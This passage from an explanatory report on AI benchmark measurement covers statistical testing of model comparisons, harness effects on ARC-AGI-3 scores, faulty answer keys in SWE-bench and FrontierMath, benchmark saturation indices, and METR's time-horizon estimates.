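The second model's lead would be 4 points, plus or minus 7.5. The scores of two equally good models would differ by at least 4 points about 30% of the time, so this lead would not show that the second model is better.

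But both models answered the same questions, and much of the luck was therefore common to both. If the lawyers happened to write an easy set, both scores went up. The comparison should use only the questions that separate the models:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 158 | 2 |
| First model wrong | 10 | 30 |

The models disagree on 12 questions, and the second model is right on 10 of them. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of 10 or more heads in 12 tosses is $(66+12+1)/4096$, or 1.9%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result the other way gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Comparing the models question by question also shrinks the margin of error on the 4-point lead from 7.5 points to about 3.4.

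A reader could not calculate the p-value from the two averages alone. The models could also have scored 160 and 168 by disagreeing on 48 questions, with the second model correct on 28 of them and the first on the other 20. The p-value would then be about 0.3. The reader also needs to know how each model did on each question, which is one more reason to publish item-level data.

A p-value of 0.04 is also weaker evidence if someone searched through many comparisons to find it. Seven models make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one statistically significant difference on average.

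### The questions on the test and others like them

All this assumes that the developer cares about similar questions as well as the 200 on the test. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether they mean benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed items, or generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the potential items like them.

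Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Generalised accuracy is also uncertain because the lawyers could have written other questions. If they ask each of $n$ questions $k$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nk}$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variation between questions in how likely the model is to get them right, and $\sigma_W^2$ is the variation between runs of the same question. Benchmark accuracy involves only the second term. Suppose the first model always gets 140 of the tenancy questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 40. Its expected score is 80%, with $\sigma_B^2 = 0.11$ and $\sigma_W^2 = 0.05$, and the 95% margins are as follows.

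| Runs of each question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±5.5 points |
| 10 | ±1.0 | ±4.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.6 |

Repeating the questions can give a precise measure of the model's accuracy on these 200 questions (benchmark accuracy), but it only slightly improves the estimate of its accuracy on similar questions (generalised accuracy). The ordinary formula gives a margin of error of 5.5 points, which is right for generalised accuracy after one run but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's online summary, describes the same pattern in real results from GPQA-Diamond. It adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A company could then truthfully say that its model beat a rival on GPQA-Diamond, even though a buyer would lack good evidence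 that it would do better on other science questions.

Keller and colleagues also tried the generalised linear mixed model, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simple version takes the item response equation from the previous section and treats the difficulties $b_i$ as random draws from a bell curve, $b_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$, whose width $\sigma$ the researcher estimates from the data. A new item would be another draw from the same curve, so the researcher can calculate generalised accuracy by averaging a model's chance of success over the curve. The method is called "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities, the abilities of these particular models, with random ones, the item difficulties.

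They ran 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave about the same accuracy for each system as plain averaging, but with narrower margins of error. For generalised accuracy, the simple average of one result per question had the widest margins, the mixed model had the narrowest, and averaging over repeated runs fell in between.

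The extra precision depends on assumptions, such as that question difficulties follow a bell curve. If they fall into two clumps instead, such as trivial and impossible, the narrow margins may be wrong. NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check the assumptions. However, the method cannot establish which questions count as "similar". GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions are not a random sample of all science questions, and the new ImageNet pictures showed how far scores can move when researchers try to rebuild a test from the same source.

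The method may be more useful for learning about the items. Chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how the models did, either because people and models struggle with different questions or because the labels were poor. An item that looks far harder than its neighbours is also worth checking for an error in the answer key.

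Keller and colleagues also found different patterns of variation behind two similar averages. A group of the models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent when the same question was repeated, and results varied more from one question to another. On the logic task, more of the variation came from the models changing their answers to the same question.

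For a user, an agent's consistency can matter as much as its average score. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that people can plan around an agent's failures only if it fails on the same tasks each time. If a chatbot were always wrong about evictions, for example, a housing office could send those questions to a human adviser. The researchers ran 14 models on each task five times and found that consistency and other measures of reliability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. They want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas its draft guidance treats them mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision.

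### One model, two harnesses

None of these margins accounts for the effect of the harness. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the foundation's reasoning benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a lower score with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write down. It reports a higher score with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense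 a long history so that play can continue.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores are the best in their respective columns and come from different rows. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Reasoning effort made a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the other. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

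OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

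OpenAI concludes that evaluators should use these settings because they match how people use its products. The company benefits from the higher scores, but the argument is sound for anyone who wants to predict what the product will do. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and because it thinks a future system with human-like general intelligence should manage under those conditions. Identical conditions can still favour some models, because a model trained to rely on retained reasoning loses more when the harness deletes that reasoning.

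Both scores describe the model together with some software, and I don't think either is wrong unless people report it without naming that software. The comparison that spread most widely after the launch set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had taken the test under the Standard harness and Astra had not. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had run this comparison itself. Under the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

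The choice of harness has an unusually large effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores, but it also matters on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix bugs in real software. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch's finding that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. A 5-point lead would therefore mean very little if the models used different harnesses.

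The company that hosts a model can affect its score even more. When Epoch ran GPQA-Diamond on the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 hosting services, the model scored around 80% on some and below 40% on others. Some services cut answers short or failed to pass on the right settings. A buyer who chose the model for its published score of 80% could therefore end up using a service where the same model scores below 40%.

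A computer's memory limits can affect the result. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents work inside containers, which are sealed-off parts of a machine. Anthropic found that if the system stops a container as soon as it exceeds its memory allowance, a brief spike can end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The benchmark's own leaderboard uses a more lenient system, so Anthropic's engineers ran the test under six different resource limits to see how much the limits affected scores.

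Developers also change their methods between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that Anthropic has switched between averaging 5 and 10 runs for GPQA. On the AIME mathematics exam, OpenAI scored one model on the most common of 64 answers and a later model on the most common of 8. Averaging over more runs makes a score steadier but should not raise or lower it. Taking the most common answer can raise it, because a model that is right 60% of the time on a question can end up getting it right nearly every time. The two AIME scores therefore come from different procedures.

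### When the answer key is wrong

If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect solver scores 95%. Running the test again doesn't fix this, and neither does adding questions if the people writing the key keep making mistakes at the same rate. With 20,000 questions, the margin of error would be tiny, but the perfect solver would still score about 95% instead of 100%.

The effect on other models follows from a short calculation. Let $a$ be the share of questions a model truly gets right, $e$ the share of wrong keys, and $m$ the chance that a wrong answer happens to match a wrong key. If the wrong keys are spread evenly over easy and hard questions, the expected score is

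$$a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e\,m$$

With four options and random mistakes, $m$ is one third. A model that is right 80% of the time would score about 76.3%, so it loses 3.7 points while the perfect solver loses 5. Wrong keys therefore lower the best models' scores the most and shrink their measured lead over the others. A score of 99% on such a test is a warning sign, because the model must be matching some of the wrong keys.

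Wrong answer keys distort measures of confidence much more than they distort accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives its answer and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. A perfect solver that is 99% sure of every answer should score 0.0001. If 5% of the keys are wrong, it scores 0.049, about 490 times worse, and looks badly overconfident. The Princeton researchers saw this kind of distortion in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When they removed tasks with known grading errors, nearly every agent proved better at predicting its own failures than it had seemed.

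### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

A coding benchmark's answer key is a set of automatic tests. Each SWE-bench problem comes from a bug report or feature request that someone resolved by changing the code of one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report or request and the old code, but not the tests, and writes its own fix. The model passes if the new code passes the tests that came with the human fix and doesn't break anything else.

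OpenAI had already tried to remove bad problems in 2024, when three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults.

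Most of the faults made the tests too demanding. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the human fix that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to change a program that draws diagrams of code, and its tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation". The problem never mentioned that name, so a good solution that used a different one would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For one of these problems, the human fix had dealt with three separate bugs, but the description given to the model covered only one.

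The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, which is where unfair tests are most likely to be. It found faults in 82 of them, or 16.4% of the full 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The true figure could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Those are unlikely to have impossibly strict tests, since o3 solved them consistently, but some may have tests so weak that a bad fix passes, and an audit of failures can't find those.

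If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best published result at the time was 80.9%. But some of the problems may be solvable. OpenAI calls them extremely difficult or impossible, and its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by what the model had seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

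### SWE-bench Pro, twice

The day after that recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* advised against the switch. Its author had used Anthropic's model Claude to help audit 100 randomly chosen problems. The most common fault was overly lenient tests. One task was to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address, so neither checked the new feature. The tests for another task required a wrong answer, that 3 was among the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, because the project's programmers had made that mistake and only corrected it later.

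A random sample can support an estimate for the whole benchmark, although with 100 tasks the margin of error is as much as 10 percentage points. It also includes tasks that models pass, which is probably one reason this audit found so many lenient tests. But if Claude misread a test, the author might have missed the mistake, and the audit lacked the several independent reviewers per task that OpenAI used.

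OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that examined the 731 public tasks and the models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed only the flagged tasks, in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

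The two paths are not fully independent, because both started with the same 286 tasks. Any broken task that the filter missed counts as sound, which could make the estimate too low. The engineers also knew they were reading suspicious cases, which could make the estimate too high. To limit this, they had to form their own view of each task before seeing the automatic analysis. Reviewing a random sample of the other 445 tasks would show roughly how many broken ones the filter missed.

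The best model score had risen to 80.3% by then, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these presumably had tests that were too weak, which the engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in only 4.1%. In other cases the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that nobody had written down. Correcting the score therefore requires fixing the tasks and running the models again, because subtracting 30 points or treating 70% as the maximum would not account for the broken tasks that models pass.

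OpenAI organised both audits, chose the reviewers and sells models that compete on both benchmarks, so an outside check is desirable. But its published examples include the problem text and the tests, so any programmer can see that those faults are real. The LessWrong audit also supports the general conclusion about SWE-bench Pro, though its author stressed a different fault.

### FrontierMath and the trouble with secret keys

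Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath contains original problems by expert mathematicians, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the results before Epoch released new scores. Epoch corrected the problems and ran the models again.

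The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

The hardest problems had errors about as often as the others, but Epoch removed 14% of the hardest and less than 2% of the rest, perhaps because mistakes in research-level problems are harder to repair.

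Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcement, reports that scores rose after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The old version therefore understated how much models could do and, like ImageNet, was better for ranking them than for judging their ability.

Unlike the SWE-bench problems, almost all of FrontierMath is private. This helps keep the answers out of training data, but it also keeps most people outside Epoch from noticing mistakes. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it, and Epoch has published only twelve problems. In 2025, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that the first public example made no sense as stated. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed that the formula was wrong. Apparently nobody had reported the error before, although anyone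 could read the problem.

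## Saturation: when a benchmark can no longer separate the best models

Within three months after Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved all but one of the 43 problems in the benchmark's hardest tier. The repair had made the scores more accurate, but a better model could now solve at most one more problem in that tier. Researchers call a benchmark in this state saturated.

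### Saturation, stagnation and mastery

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated.

Suppose the five best models all score between 60% and 61% on the invented tenancy test. This is stagnation, because the best model still misses almost 80 of the 200 questions, and a new kind of model could pull ahead. The current models may share a weakness, the test may be too noisy to separate them, or some items may be faulty. If the five models scored between 97% and 98%, the best one could get only four more questions right.

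The two states can be hard to distinguish because nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, models clustered at 90% may already be at the ceiling.

A benchmark can still separate models after they outscore people. If tenancy lawyers average 80% on a test and two models get 85% and 95%, the test still shows a 10-point gap between the models. Some people nevertheless call a benchmark saturated once models match human scores. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation, partly because researchers often don't have them or measure them inconsistently.

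Saturation also doesn't imply mastery. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete only 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Saturation is good news, though, if the test validly measures a well-defined task. A housing office that found five models tied at 98% on a valid test of tenancy advice could buy the cheapest.

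### An index of saturation

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard with the gap that chance could produce. They begin with the number of items, $n$, and reduce it to an "effective" number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1, and their default is 0.5, which is the same as taking the square root. If the best model scores $s_1$ and the fifth scores $s_5$, the standard error of the gap between them is

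$$SE_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

This is the usual formula for two models on separate sets of questions, except that $n_{\text{eff}}$ replaces $n$. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives $R$, and the index is calculated from $R$:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_{\Delta}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the first and fifth models have the same score, $R$ is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap between their scores grows, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low when the index is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high from 0.9 upwards.

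Take a benchmark with 400 items on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93%. The result depends heavily on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Effective items | Standard error of the gap | $R$ | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33.6 points | 0.06 | 0.996 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 20 | 7.5 points | 0.27 | 0.93 | Very high |
| 1 | 400 | 1.7 points | 1.19 | 0.24 | Low |

The models and their answers are the same in every row. Akhtar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 because the benchmarks in their study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With $\alpha$ at 1, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated.

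But the reason to use a large test is to detect small differences. The default setting treats 400 questions as if they were 20, which makes the standard error about 4.5 times larger. For 10,000 questions, it is 10 times larger, so the index could label the benchmark highly saturated even when the first and fifth models were nearly six ordinary standard errors apart, a gap that is almost certainly not due to chance.

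Some discount is defensible because items that share a text are not independent, and differences between harnesses do not shrink as a test gets longer. But neither problem justifies 0.5 specifically, and the right discount would vary by benchmark.

The index measures how tightly scores bunch together, not whether the differences between them are statistically significant, so a benchmark labelled "low" can still fail to separate the models. In the last row of the table, the gap is 2 points, but it would have to be about 3.3 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

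Akhtar and colleagues give figures for five example benchmarks. The last column of this table, calculated from those figures, shows the index with every item counted in full.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Index, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
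| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

The index's saturation rating for MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, falls from "very high" to "low". Most people would still call the benchmark saturated, because its five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

Only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the study keep the same label when $\alpha$ changes from 0.5 to 1. Using the third model instead of the fifth also changes more than half of the labels. The order of the benchmarks is much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. An agency could therefore use the index to decide which benchmarks in its catalogue to examine first, but it shouldn't drop one because of its label alone.

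The index also has no term for how close the scores are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench gets the highest value of the five even though its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, but the index alone cannot distinguish it from saturation.

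### Sixty benchmarks

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues collected the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others from widely cited papers and targeted searches, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and known faults.

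At the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. These counts include stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench and would change with a different $\alpha$, so "nearly half" only roughly describes how often leading models have similar scores.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. Age had one of the two most consistent effects in a regression that considered several properties at once, but the study can't show that age itself causes saturation. Developers may have spent years tuning their models to the older tests, or the older tests may have been easier.

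The sample may also leave out some of the benchmarks that saturated fastest. Saturation is a common reason for developers to abandon a benchmark, and one abandoned after two or three reports was less likely to be included.

Size was the other consistent predictor, with larger tests less saturated. Part of this result follows from the index itself, which depends on the number of items, $n$. If two benchmarks have identical scores, the one with more items has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index. Larger tests are better at detecting small differences, but this can be shown without studying 60 benchmarks.

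Several features that people expect to keep a benchmark useful for longer made little or no difference:

| Feature | Benchmarks with and without it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | 4 and 56 | No significant difference |
| Open-ended answers | 31 and 28 | No meaningful difference |
| Items not built from templates | 46 and 14 | No significant difference |
| More than one language | 16 and 44 | Less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |

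Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark creators should not rely on private test sets alone to prevent saturation. The study's four private benchmarks are too few to establish that secrecy has no effect. If the 29 "high" saturation labels were assigned at random among the 60 benchmarks, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four private ones received one. So even if none of the four had been saturated, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. The conclusion is still plausible, because secrecy keeps answers out of training data but does not stop models from getting better at the task.

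Benchmarks written by experts looked more durable, as they were less saturated than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues cite the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example of a test that had lasted. But their scores for individual models come from 2025 systems such as GPT-5, and newer models now do well on some of the expert-written tests.

### Fourteen months on FrontierMath

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had solved six of 48 problems, or 13%. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

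The last score comes from the corrected set, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier scores. If all 19 problems that Epoch corrected or removed had been unsolvable, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on the old set. Even then, the corrections would explain less than half of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

ARC-AGI-3 was declared saturated even faster. ARC Prize released it in March 2026, and in September OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" it with a score of 99.9%. Astra got that score using the harness with OpenAI's own memory features. Its best score under the Standard harness was 62.7%, so how much room the same puzzles leave for improvement can depend heavily on the harness.

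OpenAI also uses the word differently from Akhtar and colleagues. Under their definition, a benchmark is not saturated if one model scores 99.9% but the other leading models are far behind, because it still separates the first from the fifth. A buyer may still be able to use such a benchmark to compare today's models, but OpenAI can't use it to find out whether Astra's successor is better.

Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A public body that spends two years choosing a test and writing it into a rule could find that the best models already score near the maximum.

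### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has a suite of software tasks that ran out of room in another way. Instead of a percentage, METR reports how long a task a model can handle. It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

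$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for the task and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

To estimate $h$, METR needs easier tasks that the model usually completes and harder ones that it usually fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice the previous leader's, but nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the measurement was noisy.

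The next record was no clearer. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite could still have shown that a much stronger model was better than Mythos, but not by how much.

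The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In March 2026, METR reported that other reasonable curve shapes would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite only looks exhausted because METR sets the bar at 50% success, and that a bar of 80% would leave plenty of room and 95% even more. This is a fair point about the tasks, and users who need reliable work should care more about horizons at higher success rates anyway. But those horizons are harder to measure. The same alternative curves that lower the 50% horizons raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR estimated in January 2026 that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faults.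 If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could pass more than 98% of them, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

### Harder items

The obvious response to saturation is to write harder questions. In the simplest version of item response theory, a question provides $p(1-p)$ units of information about a model's ability, where $p$ is the model's chance of getting it right. A question that the model gets right 99% of the time provides 0.0099 units, and one it gets right half the time provides 0.25. Adding easy questions is therefore a slow way to separate the best models, since it takes about 25 of them to provide as much information as one harder question.

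A test that suits the best models will be too hard for many others. If small models score close to zero, the scores cannot help a buyer choose between them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that a harder benchmark's scores also aren't comparable with those of the saturated benchmark it replaces, so the two sets can't form a long-term trend line.

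Harder items may also measure something else. In November 2026, METR published an update to its evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

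These tasks leave models plenty of room to improve, but METR gained that room partly by accepting a less reliable way of scoring. It can no longer score all of its tasks automatically, and two members of staff may disagree about whether the same evaluation design is useful.

Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate because people take a long time to complete them. A forum discussion, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, suggests alternatives, including using AI judges to estimate difficulty without timing anyone. It acknowledges that many of the new measures would not be in human hours, the unit that made METR's chart easy to understand.

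### Refreshed items

A benchmark can also change some of its items regularly. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do this mainly to keep leaked questions from raising scores. Their index values of 0.99 and 0.77 suggest that new questions of about the same difficulty don't stop the best models' scores from bunching together. However, LiveCodeBench's value depends almost entirely on the default setting.

METR's January 2026 revision gives a good idea of how much work it takes to refresh a benchmark. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, partly because some tasks were confusing or had scoring errors. This raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

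But the estimates for older models changed too. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. Most of the change came from the tasks and random variation between runs, and a smaller part came from new testing software. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

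Comparing GPT-4's old time-horizon estimate with GPT-5's new one would mix two measuring scales. METR avoided this for 14 of the 33 models with published estimates by testing them again. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed extensive software changes. An organization that updates a benchmark should keep some old items in the new set and rerun older models while it still can.

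### Rules for retirement

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to decide in advance when they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark. Otherwise, developers can keep advertising small gains on a test that no longer separates their models. OpenAI decided on its own to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, but other companies could keep reporting them.

A rule based on the saturation index would need to fix $\alpha$, since a different value could keep a benchmark in use for years longer. It may be simpler to start with the difference that matters to users. For example, the housing office might pay more for a model only if its advice was correct at least 5 percentage points more often. It could then keep using a test that can detect a gap of that size, and retire the test once the best model came within 5 points of the ceiling, because no later model could score 5 points higher.

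Retiring a saturated benchmark breaks the historical record and removes a test that may still be useful for weaker models. MATH-500 can't rank the leading systems, but it might still help a company choose a small model to run on a phone. A saturated benchmark can also show that an update has made a model worse, for example if its score falls from 99% to 90%. An agency could therefore leave the benchmark in the catalogue and mark it as "no longer separates leading models".

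### Joining benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to preserve the historical record by combining many benchmarks. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of items. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

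where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI notes that a steep curve suggests a benchmark will saturate quickly, while a shallower one can separate models over a wider range.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks to each other. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%. With $a_b$ set to 1, the newer model is 2 units more capable. On a hard benchmark, the newer model scores 27% and the latest model scores 73%, a difference of another 2 units. The latest model is therefore 4 units more capable than the old one, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

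This works only if the steepness $a_b$ is right. If the hard benchmark's $a_b$ were 2, the latest model would be 1 unit ahead of the newer one instead of 2. One shared model isn't enough to detect a wrong steepness, so the method needs many models with scores on both benchmarks. Those scores should also be well below the ceiling, because the same error in score causes a larger error in capability near it. When $a_b$ is 1, measuring 99% instead of 98% shifts the capability estimate by 0.7 units, while measuring 51% instead of 50% shifts it by 0.04.

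Epoch AI applies the method to 41 benchmarks and sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the result "saturation-proof", because models remain comparable as individual benchmarks saturate. But this depends on harder benchmarks being added, since the index could not separate the best models if they reached the top of all 41.

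Enough models must also have been tested on both the new benchmarks and the old ones. Anthropic built an internal version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation, there are so few links between Anthropic's data and the public data that its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, even though the two indices use the same method.

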